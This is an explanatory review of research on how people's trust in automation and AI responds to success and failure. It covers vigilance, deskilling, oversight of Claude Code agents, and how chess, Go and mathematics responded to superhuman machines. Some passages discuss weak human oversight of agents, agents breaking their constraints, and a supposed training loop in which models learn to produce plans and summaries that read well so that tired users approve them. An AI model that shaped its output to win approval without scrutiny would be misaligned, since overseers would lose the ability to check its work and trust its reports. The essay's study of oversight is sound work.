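People mostly learn what an automated system can do by watching its results, although awe may persuade some to adopt one quickly. When a system starts doing better than they expected, their trust often rises, though usually by less than the results justify and sometimes not at all. How much it rises depends largely on what they believed before, which successes they saw, and whether anyone explained the improvement.

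Most of the evidence comes from systems that succeed and fail at a steady rate. In a few experiments, the system became more reliable partway through, and in another, researchers promised people a certain result and deliberately exceeded it.

### What a run of successes should do to a belief

Trust is an attitude based largely on a belief about how often the system is right. The simplest way to revise that belief is to keep a running record of the system's results.

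In a hypothetical example, a newcomer and a veteran use the same system. The newcomer has seen it succeed in 7 of 10 attempts, and the veteran in 70 of 100. The developer then upgrades the system without telling them, and each sees 20 successes in a row. Each person is right 80% of the time when working alone, and delegates to the system only if it seems more accurate than that.

| Illustration | Newcomer | Veteran |
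|---|---|---|
| Record before the upgrade | 7 of 10 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Record after 20 successes | 27 of 30 (90%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Delegates to the system? | Yes | No |
| Successes in a row needed to pass 80% | 6 | 51 |

The newcomer and the veteran began with the same estimate and then saw the same evidence, but only the newcomer delegates. Each new result moves a person's estimate by the difference between the result and the estimate, divided by the number of results that person has seen so far. The newcomer's first new success closes one eleventh of the gap between 70% and 100%, while the veteran's closes less than one hundredth of it. Long experience can therefore greatly slow adjustment to a sudden improvement.

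This is a simple case of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It assumes that the system's reliability is fixed, so it gives last year's results the same weight as this morning's. An upgrade breaks that assumption. A system that was still right only 70% of the time would produce 20 successes in a row about once in 1,250 tries, so a veteran who considered whether the system had changed would have strong grounds to think it had. The newcomer would have weaker grounds, because a system that had been 85% accurate all along could easily have scored 7 out of 10. The veteran's long record helps them detect a change, but if they keep averaging in the old results, they will be slower to recognize how much the system has improved. If the developer announced that it had replaced the system, the veteran would have reason to start a new record.

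### How people respond to each result

People do not seem to average in this way. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next answer would be correct. The adviser's reliability changed without warning, sometimes for the better. It rose from 60% to 75% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another.

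The students' estimates followed these changes with a lag and never fully caught up, yet the latest result had a large effect on their next estimate. The equal-weight model in the illustration cannot produce that pattern. Among the students whose pattern the researchers could identify, it best described no more than 9% in any condition.

A model with two speeds of learning did best overall. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and each result moves both estimates towards it by a fraction of the gap, called the learning rate. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ widely, since this suggests that something has changed. In the group whose adviser improved from 60% to 75%, the average learning rate was 3% for the slow estimate and 38% for the fast one. At those rates, the slow estimate would need 23 successes in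 a row to close half its gap to 100%, while the fast one would need two.

The students also varied widely. Depending on the condition, a model with no learning best fit between 7% and 47% of those with an identifiable pattern. The highest figure came from a group whose adviser became only slightly and temporarily worse, so the students in it had little to learn.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far people fall short of the Bayesian standard. They had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI on three kinds of task, for ten rounds each. They scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered or let the AI answer, then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one,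 and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

Before each task, participants also said what they would believe after a hypothetical success or failure. Someone who expects one failure to cut their estimate from 70% to 40% holds that belief less firmly than someone who expects it to fall only to 68%. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much each person's estimate should have changed after each real result. The estimates changed in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have.

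In the illustration, a newcomer who moved half as far would reach 80% after the 20 successes instead of 90%, and the veteran would go from 70% to 72.5%. Since 80% is no better than working alone, even the newcomer would have no clear reason to delegate. But the true shortfall may be a little smaller than half, because people answer questions about imaginary results imprecisely, and these errors in the benchmark tend to make the response to it look weaker than it is.

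One group of researchers found a strong response to the latest result, while the other found a weak one. This may be because people's adjustments shrink less with experience than those under the Bayesian rule, which are large at first and tiny later. People would then react too little during the first ten results, which is all that Biswas and colleagues observed for each task, and too much after a hundred. The students who classified ships each saw at least 120 results.

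### When trust does not follow reliability

Both studies measured how often people expected the system to be right. Results can be less encouraging when people are asked about trust itself. According to *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), earlier results by Rittenberg and colleagues suggested that trust would fall even among people whose automation was becoming more reliable. The proposed reason is that these people first use the system when it is least reliable, which may stop trust from developing.

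*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which people received immediate feedback on how they had done with the automation's help. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability. Their performance, however, rose and fell with its reliability.

People can benefit from an improvement without trusting the system more. One reason may be that they estimate whether the next answer will be right only from how well the system is performing now, while their trust also depends on whether they expect that performance to last. Someone whose satnav misdirected them in March may agree in June that it has been right for weeks and still not want to depend on it for a trip to the airport.

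### From belief to delegation

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about the AI strongly affected whether they delegated to it. The odds of delegating were about 21% higher when a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher. They were about 14% lower when the participant's self-confidence was 10 points higher and their belief about the AI was unchanged. Improving an AI may therefore have little effect on delegation if users also become more confident in themselves.

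Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A participant whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 90% of the time would therefore have started the grammar task with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who believed it was right 50% of the time, even though the AI got most of the grammar wrong.

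Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict as a general rule, because if one company built both abilities into one system, skill at the first task is some evidence of skill at the second. The carry-over misled people in this experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracies independently, and participants could not have known this. But real systems are often uneven too, and a user who has just watched an agent write an excellent letter may well expect too much when it calculates a refund.

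People also apply general beliefs to individual cases. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people how well they and an AI could judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then saw twelve people's details, such as age, education and occupation, and rated how well suited they and the AI were to judging each case. They never learned whether the AI had been right.

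Among people with no other information, those whose general rating of the AI was 10 points higher tended to rate it about 5 points higher on individual cases. The group's ratings averaged roughly 75 on individual cases and 65 in general, a 10-point gap that Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". The gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 3 points among people who received only information about where the AI performed well and badly.

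The name is a little misleading, because the ratings were optimistic only compared with what the same people had said earlier. The AI was 77% accurate when the researchers tested it, and the ratings were closer to that figure than the general beliefs were. This comparison is loose, since people rated how well suited the AI was to the task and didn't estimate its accuracy. Participants saw no results, so the experiment shows how a first impression affects later judgements, but not how success changes that impression.

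Missing feedback most affects people who have given up on a system. In the ship and grammar experiments, participants saw the machine's answer even when they had not relied on it, but outside the laboratory, a user who stops delegating usually stops seeing results. The veteran in the illustration needs 51 successes in a row to change their mind, but will see none if they have cancelled their subscription. Undertrust can therefore outlast the faults that caused it. Overtrust is more likely to be corrected, because a user who relies on a system keeps getting evidence about it as long as they check the results.

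### Impressive successes and silly mistakes

The running record counts every success equally, but according to *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), people take difficulty into account. The paper proposes that they judge an AI roughly as they would judge a student in an exam. A student who solves the hardest problem can probably solve the easier ones, and one who fails the easiest probably can't solve the rest. This reasoning works for students because people broadly agree on which problems are hard, but it can fail for an AI because different problems may be hard for it.

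Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People in their sample got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, got 82%. The AI did no worse on problems most people failed than on problems most people solved, but participants expected it to. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of the AI's chance of solving it by about 3 points. Participants predicting a person's answers, which difficulty did help predict, lowered their estimates by 6.5 points.

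After learning how an AI had done on one problem, people changed their expectations of how it would do on another. A success raised those expectations more if the first problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy for humans.

A longer experiment tested whether practice corrects this. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. If the two kinds were equally common, this would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for always choosing the AI.

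At the end, 34% of participants who had worked with a human-like AI, which had a name and appeared to type its answers, chose the AI for both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" with no human features, 15% did so. The best policy was found by 55% of participants with the human-like AI and 73% with the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the result suggests that an AI's success at hard problems can lead people to trust it with easy ones that it handles worse than they do, and that giving it a human manner makes this more likely.

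The same habit can lower trust too far. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Half saw reasonable mistakes and half saw strange ones, but other parents had rated the two sets as equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a strange one.

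Strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's performance 80% more than reasonable ones did. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. About 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the choice of link is the more reliable result. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so some of those who avoided it probably missed good advice.

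In a mathematical model of a technology that improves over time, Dreyfuss and Raux show that this way of judging would delay adoption and then lead to overuse. People hold off at first because an AI that still makes silly mistakes looks incapable. Once its successes convince them that it is capable, they use it even for tasks that people do better. Dreyfuss and Raux derived this pattern from assumptions and did not observe it, but it suggests that the same person could undertrust a system one year and overtrust it the next.

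The kind of improvement therefore matters too. The manager may start trusting the agent with the invoices after an upgrade lets it write to a client in flawless Japanese, but may not notice an upgrade that only stops it from confusing two clients called Smith, although the second upgrade could be worth more to the business.

### Getting more than the system promised

In most of these experiments, participants formed their own expectations. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave participants an expectation and then violated it. Psychologists use the term "expectancy violation" when someone or something behaves differently from what a person expected, for better or worse.

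Penn State's article about the research, *To explain or not?*, describes the procedure. The researchers built a fictitious dating website and recruited 227 single people in the United States. Participants answered questions about their interests and the traits they wanted in a partner. The site told them that it "normally generates five 'Top Picks' for each user". It then showed some people five picks, with a message confirming that this was normal, and showed others two or ten, with a message that this was unusual. It also offered either a detailed explanation of its algorithm, a concise one or none, which made nine versions of the site. Participants later rated their trust in the system.

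People who received ten picks were pleased but also curious about the reason for the good result. Sun, who led the research, had expected them to take it at face value. Sun and colleagues report that detailed explanations increased trust and people's sense of understanding the system when it delivered either more or less than promised. Concise explanations worked better when it delivered exactly what was promised.

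Penn State's article reports the results somewhat differently, saying that a simple explanation was enough to raise trust when the site overdelivered and that people needed a detailed one only when it underdelivered. The researchers' summary in the journal, which is the better guide, groups overdelivery and underdelivery together. In both accounts, people wanted an explanation for an unexpectedly generous result and trusted the system more when they got one.

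Their curiosity makes sense, because more matches are not always better. Ten matches might mean that the algorithm had found twice as many suitable people, or that it had accepted less suitable ones. Sundar, another of the researchers, suggests that users might also blame themselves and conclude that their criteria were too broad. The participants could not meet their matches to check, but they could learn from an explanation whether the extra matches were an improvement. Someone who watches an AI solve twenty problems in a row doesn't need an explanation to know that it did well.

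The experiment had only about 25 people for each of its nine versions, and it tested one surprise in one setting. It provides little evidence of how trust changes after the tenth good surprise, when people's expectations may have changed.

Walther, who also worked on the experiment and has long studied such violations between people, says that people seem not to hesitate to ask a machine why it did something surprising. Asking a person can be intrusive and awkward, so someone surprised by another person tends instead to like them either more or less, and then approach or avoid them. The manager whose agent writes an unexpectedly brilliant reply can ask how it knew that the client preferred a refund to a voucher, and the answer may reveal either good judgement or a lucky guess.

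### Do failures count for more than successes?

Researchers often report that a failure damages trust more than a success builds it. Part of this difference is arithmetic. The newcomer in the illustration, with 27 successes in 30, estimates that the system is right 90% of the time. One more success would raise the estimate by 0.3 percentage points, while a failure would lower it by 2.9, or nine times as much. This difference can arise without prejudice against machines, because someone who expects success learns little when it comes. If the system is in fact right 90% of the time, it will produce nine successes for every failure on average, so the two effects balance out.

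The two-speed model that Strickland and colleagues favoured predicts a sharper imbalance. With its average settings for the group whose adviser improved from 60% to 75%, three failures in a row would push the fast and slow estimates far enough apart to trigger a switch, and a reported estimate that started at 60% would drop to about 14%. No run of successes would trigger a switch, because there is less room above 60% than below it, so the estimate would have to climb at the slow rate. These settings are averages over very different people and may not describe anyone exactly, but they show how trust could rise gradually and fall suddenly without any special dislike of failure.

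*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they expect machines to make no mistakes, a belief called the "perfect automation" schema. Someone who expects this is unlikely to be impressed when a machine gets things right.

Algorithm aversion is the best-known example of the claim that people adjust their trust more than the evidence justifies. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose subtitle states that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Biswas and colleagues summarise the finding as people losing more trust after seeing a few errors than Bayesian updating would suggest. People then rely less even on algorithms that are better than the alternative. That makes the avoidance a mistake, since someone who could do better alone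 would be right to stop using the algorithm.

Other researchers, including Logg and colleagues (2019), have found algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. The two findings need not conflict, because people who have watched a machine make mistakes have evidence of its errors that others lack. The newer experiments fit this explanation. Spitzer and Holstein's participants saw no results and rated the AI favourably on individual cases. The investors studied by Schaap and colleagues had only a promised return to judge by, and they readily chose an algorithm that offered more. The parents who turned away from Dewey had just read several of its mistakes. But these experiments differed in many other ways, and none of them isolated the effect of seeing an error.

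Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that both reactions could arise partly because people treat an AI's performance on one task as a sign of its general ability. They would then rely on it too widely after an impressive success and reject it too broadly after a silly mistake. Two colleagues using the same agent could reach opposite conclusions if one saw it make sense of a complicated contract and the other saw it get the date wrong.

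## What happens to vigilance and skill when a system keeps performing well?

Someone who has watched a system succeed for months has good reason to check it less. But people notice fewer faults when they stop expecting them, and they may lose skills they no longer use. Vigilance can return as soon as something looks wrong, but lost skills take practice to recover. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from systems that usually worked well, and concerns how people performed when the system made a mistake or was unavailable.

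### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. They leave operators the tasks they could not automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators must therefore handle the hard cases without the practice they used to get from easy ones.

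Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring an industrial process may perform like a novice when taking over. An experienced operator can move the process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. If the readings swing up and down, an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own corrections are clumsy. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. The first automated plants had operators who had once run them by hand, and some people worried that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

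Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could stay visually attentive for only about half an hour when little happened on a display. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator must also judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than the operator does.

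Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She related this to how much skill matters to the people who have it, including the confidence that they could take over if they had to. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have so few chances to practise.

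The argument matters most when someone has to keep the process running, as with an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. The manager with the complaint can usually stop the agent and answer the client tomorrow, so rusty skills would do less harm there than in a cockpit.

### Complacency and missed errors

Later experiments tested how well people monitor automation that seldom fails. Participants typically did some tasks by hand while an automated system handled another and occasionally missed a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

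In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made performance worse when the automation failed. Performance during failures was most likely to suffer when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

Whether that tradeoff is harmful overall depends on how often the system fails. In the following illustration, a system makes a tenth as many errors as before, but its users become much worse at catching those that remain.

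| In 1,000 decisions | Earlier system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 100 | 10 |
| Share that people catch | 90% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 6 |

Fewer errors get through even though people catch a much smaller share of them. If the users stopped checking altogether, 10 errors would get through, the same number as before. A drop in checking alone therefore doesn't show that people are worse off.

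But the six errors would do more harm than the ten did if they were, on average, more than two-thirds more serious, which could easily happen if the upgrade mostly removed harmless slips. People also tend to give a better system more work. If the improved system makes 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000, and people still catch 40% of its errors, 60 get through.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure separately how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm the violations do. They leave both measures out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still do well on average. The overall score covers whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions and signals when it is likely to be wrong. Across 15 models, that score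 had improved much less than accuracy.

Users can learn where to check an agent's work if its errors are always in arithmetic, but not if it makes the same number of errors at random. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents without human supervisors, so they did not measure how many errors people would have caught.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined supervision outside the laboratory, among people using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, users must approve each of the agent's actions, but they can let it act without approval.

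The Decoder reports that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and that users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

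Anthropic describes the change as a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges that some of it may come from users learning to change the default setting. People who disliked the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group. The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users are more vigilant, because a person who used to refuse a bad step before it began must now interrupt to stop it. Neither figure measures how many bad steps went unnoticed.

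A high approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter article, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, a careful user should approve 99% of them. But a careless user could refuse seven in a hundred and still approve the harmful one. To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers would need to know which requests deserved refusal.

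Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, offers better evidence on what users contribute. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Experts delegated more than novices. Each expert instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

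Experts' sessions reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, more than twice as often as novices' did. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' reached a verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. This fits Bainbridge's view that knowledge matters most when the machine gets into difficulty. It also shows that people can hand over a lot of work and still supervise it comparatively well.

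However, Claude rated both the users' expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. The study also compared different people instead of following the same people over time, so it cannot show whether delegating so much work erodes the experts' knowledge.

### Doctors working without their usual AI

Medicine provides a more direct test, because doctors sometimes work without an AI system they normally use. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

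In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

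Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

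With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than the rate the doctors had achieved before they had the AI. So in this case there was no clear gain in routine use to offset the loss. The AI would seem to help only if you looked at the later period alone, when the rate without it had fallen to 22.4%.

The study's finding has several rival explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not measure. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The four centres also performed more examinations in the later period (1,382, counting those with AI, compared with 795 earlier), and busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on this. Some of the fall could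 be a return to normal after an unusually good period, since the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, saw its rate fall by 12 points. The study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI.

In comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

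Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that an unrelated drift in ability probably does not explain the result, because people this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument makes it less likely that three months of AI use reduced skills built over decades. Doctors used to the AI's help may have looked less carefully on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible.

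A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The table shows these results beside the Polish ones. Because the two studies counted different things, only the changes within each row are comparable.

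| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline might therefore disappear once doctors get used to working alone again.

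The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. The researchers counted only larger polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and nearly two years of learning may have hidden any skill they lost. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

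AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who trained with AI performed later colonoscopies better. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain this. So far, the evidence for a lapse in attention is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill, and neither is conclusive.

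### Why people misjudge their work with AI

People can make up for weaker checking only if they realise it is weaker. The law-school-test experiments suggest that they often don't, since people who used AI overestimated their scores. In the first experiment in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, 246 Americans had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each of 20 problems. They scored about three points higher than an earlier sample who worked without AI, but on average they guessed that they had answered 16.5 problems correctly, which was 3.5 too many.

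Participants' expectations help explain the gap. Before the test, they predicted that they would solve 16.0 problems with the AI's help and that the AI would solve 16.5 by itself. Taking the test barely changed their view. They may have been reporting how good they thought the AI was instead of tracking their own performance.

The scores also suggest that many participants may have mostly accepted the AI's answers. More than half scored 14, 15 or 16, and people who reasoned independently would probably have varied more. Nobody got more than 16 right, so the average participant thought they had done better than anyone actually did.

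People solving a problem alone can take their own struggle as a warning that they might be wrong. An AI removes much of that struggle and gives them a confident explanation instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. A wrong answer to a logic problem also gives no visible sign of error, unlike a program that crashes.

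Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Such knowledge may help people understand what AI systems can generally do without helping them judge whether a particular answer is right.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer model, so it is unclear whether the result would hold. A newer model could shrink the overestimate without improving anyone's judgement. If it helped people get 19 of the 20 problems right, they could overestimate their score by at most one. If they still guessed 16.5, they would be underestimating themselves. A fair repeat would need problems hard enough for the newer model to get a similar share of them wrong.

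### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns into one argument about AI agents, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper includes no new experiments.

Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them properly, and repeated requests for permission lead people to approve without paying much attention. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work, so they become less able to recognise a bad step. Someone who starts using agents before learning the job may never acquire that ability.

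Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts this as a success, training will favour plans that read well. Later versions might produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which would encourage users to check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has examined the work.

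The best reply is that these effects are real but modest, and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time. As evidence that the harm has already begun, they cite users who report difficulty staying attentive and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI.

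The difference between searching and supervising matters, but the evidence of lasting harm is weaker. A person getting help with an essay has less to do, so lower brain activity at the time does not show that they have lost the ability to write one alone. The Polish doctors may have had only a temporary lapse, and the Norwegian doctors showed no significant decline after they stopped using AI. Experienced Claude Code users seem to adapt, though no one knows how many errors they miss. Most of this research is on people using AI to do a task, and few studies have followed people who supervise agents for months.

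The feedback loop is also unproven. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and they see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting those models. But relying less on users' approval would also weaken the loop, because careless approvals would have less influence over the next version.

People are most likely to adapt where mistakes show up quickly and do little damage, because they can then learn what to check. A programmer whose tests fail within a minute gets this feedback every day, while a doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years.

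## How have expert communities responded when machines overtook them?

Chess players also find out quickly whether they were right, and machines have played better than they do for almost three decades. Machines have outplayed Go players since 2016, and in 2026 mathematicians began to face the prospect of being surpassed too. In all three fields the machines did better than most experts expected, and most of the evidence concerns results that were correct. The experiments on losing to an AI recorded how individuals felt within minutes of a single defeat, whereas a profession has years to respond, and its members can leave, learn from the machine or change what they value.

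### Chess and its engines

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He was sure that a human player had secretly helped it choose a move, though he never proved this. Anicker (2025) explains in *When machines take over* why the accusation was plausible. Chess programs at the time combined enormous calculation with rules that programmers had written with the help of chess masters. They played well in chaotic positions but badly in those that required long-term planning, so human intuition could still have improved their play. Kasparov soon tried to popularise "advanced chess", in which human-computer teams play each other.

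By 2017 human help could only make an engine play worse. That year Google's AI company DeepMind produced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human advice on how to judge a position. An engine based on it, Leela Chess Zero, beat the best engine of the older type in 2019 and used strategies that professionals had never seen. Elite players could no longer hope to win a game against the best engine.

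People kept playing chess professionally after engines surpassed them, and they now use engines to prepare openings and test ideas before games. Anicker's study draws on 271 hours of commentary on world championships and their qualifying tournaments from 2013 to 2024, so broadcasters were still covering human matches long after Deep Blue. The commentary doesn't show how large the audience was, but chess clearly kept one.

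Chess players lost the final say over which moves are good. When commentators made an engine or computer the subject of a sentence, the verb they used most was "says" (158 times). Anicker argues that computers have come to monopolise authority within chess. Grandmasters can still win the title, but they have to accept an engine's evaluation of how well they played.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion of the board game Go. Lee said afterwards that the match had made him question whether the moves he knew were right, and realise that he "must study Go more". He retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player would now face an opponent nobody could beat.

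*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined the players who carried on. The researchers analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. To judge a move, they had KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, simulate 10,000 continuations and estimate the player's chance of winning. They compared this with the chance after the move KataGo rated best, and a smaller drop meant a better decision. If the best move gave a player a 52% chance and the actual move gave 49%, for example, the drop was three percentage points.

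They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game with its first new sequence at move 10 would score 50, and one with its first at move 20 would score 40.

Players' decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before superhuman AI, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves still scored lower on average, but by only about 0.09 points.

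Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that stage almost every game has reached a position no one has seen before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

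These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't prove that AI caused the improvement. All professionals encountered superhuman AI at about the same time, so researchers can't compare them with a group that went without it. Anything else that changed in professional Go around 2016, such as training methods or the amount of online play, could have contributed. Quality was also measured with an AI program, so players who adopted an AI's style might score well partly for that reason, although a style that beats every human is probably a good one. I think AI is still the most likely cause, given how long quality had been flat. A stronger study would compare players who got the programs early with similar players who got them late.

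The data also cannot show whether AI drove people out of the game. The study compared players with themselves over time, so weaker players leaving would not easily explain the rise. But a player who gave up in despair would appear only as a record that ends, so the finding is about people who were willing to keep competing.

### Mathematics from May to September 2026

Mathematics changed much faster than either game. The table lists the main results and how far mathematicians had confirmed them by December 2026. Several depend on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step of a proof.

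| Announced | Result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Accepted, and others have reused its method |
| September | OpenAI agents resolve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem | Formalised in Lean by OpenAI |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts | About 300 proofs formally verified, some papers retracted |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Certified in Lean, with no full human-readable proof |
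| 20 November | The same method proves the generalised version | Claimed, but not covered by the certificate |

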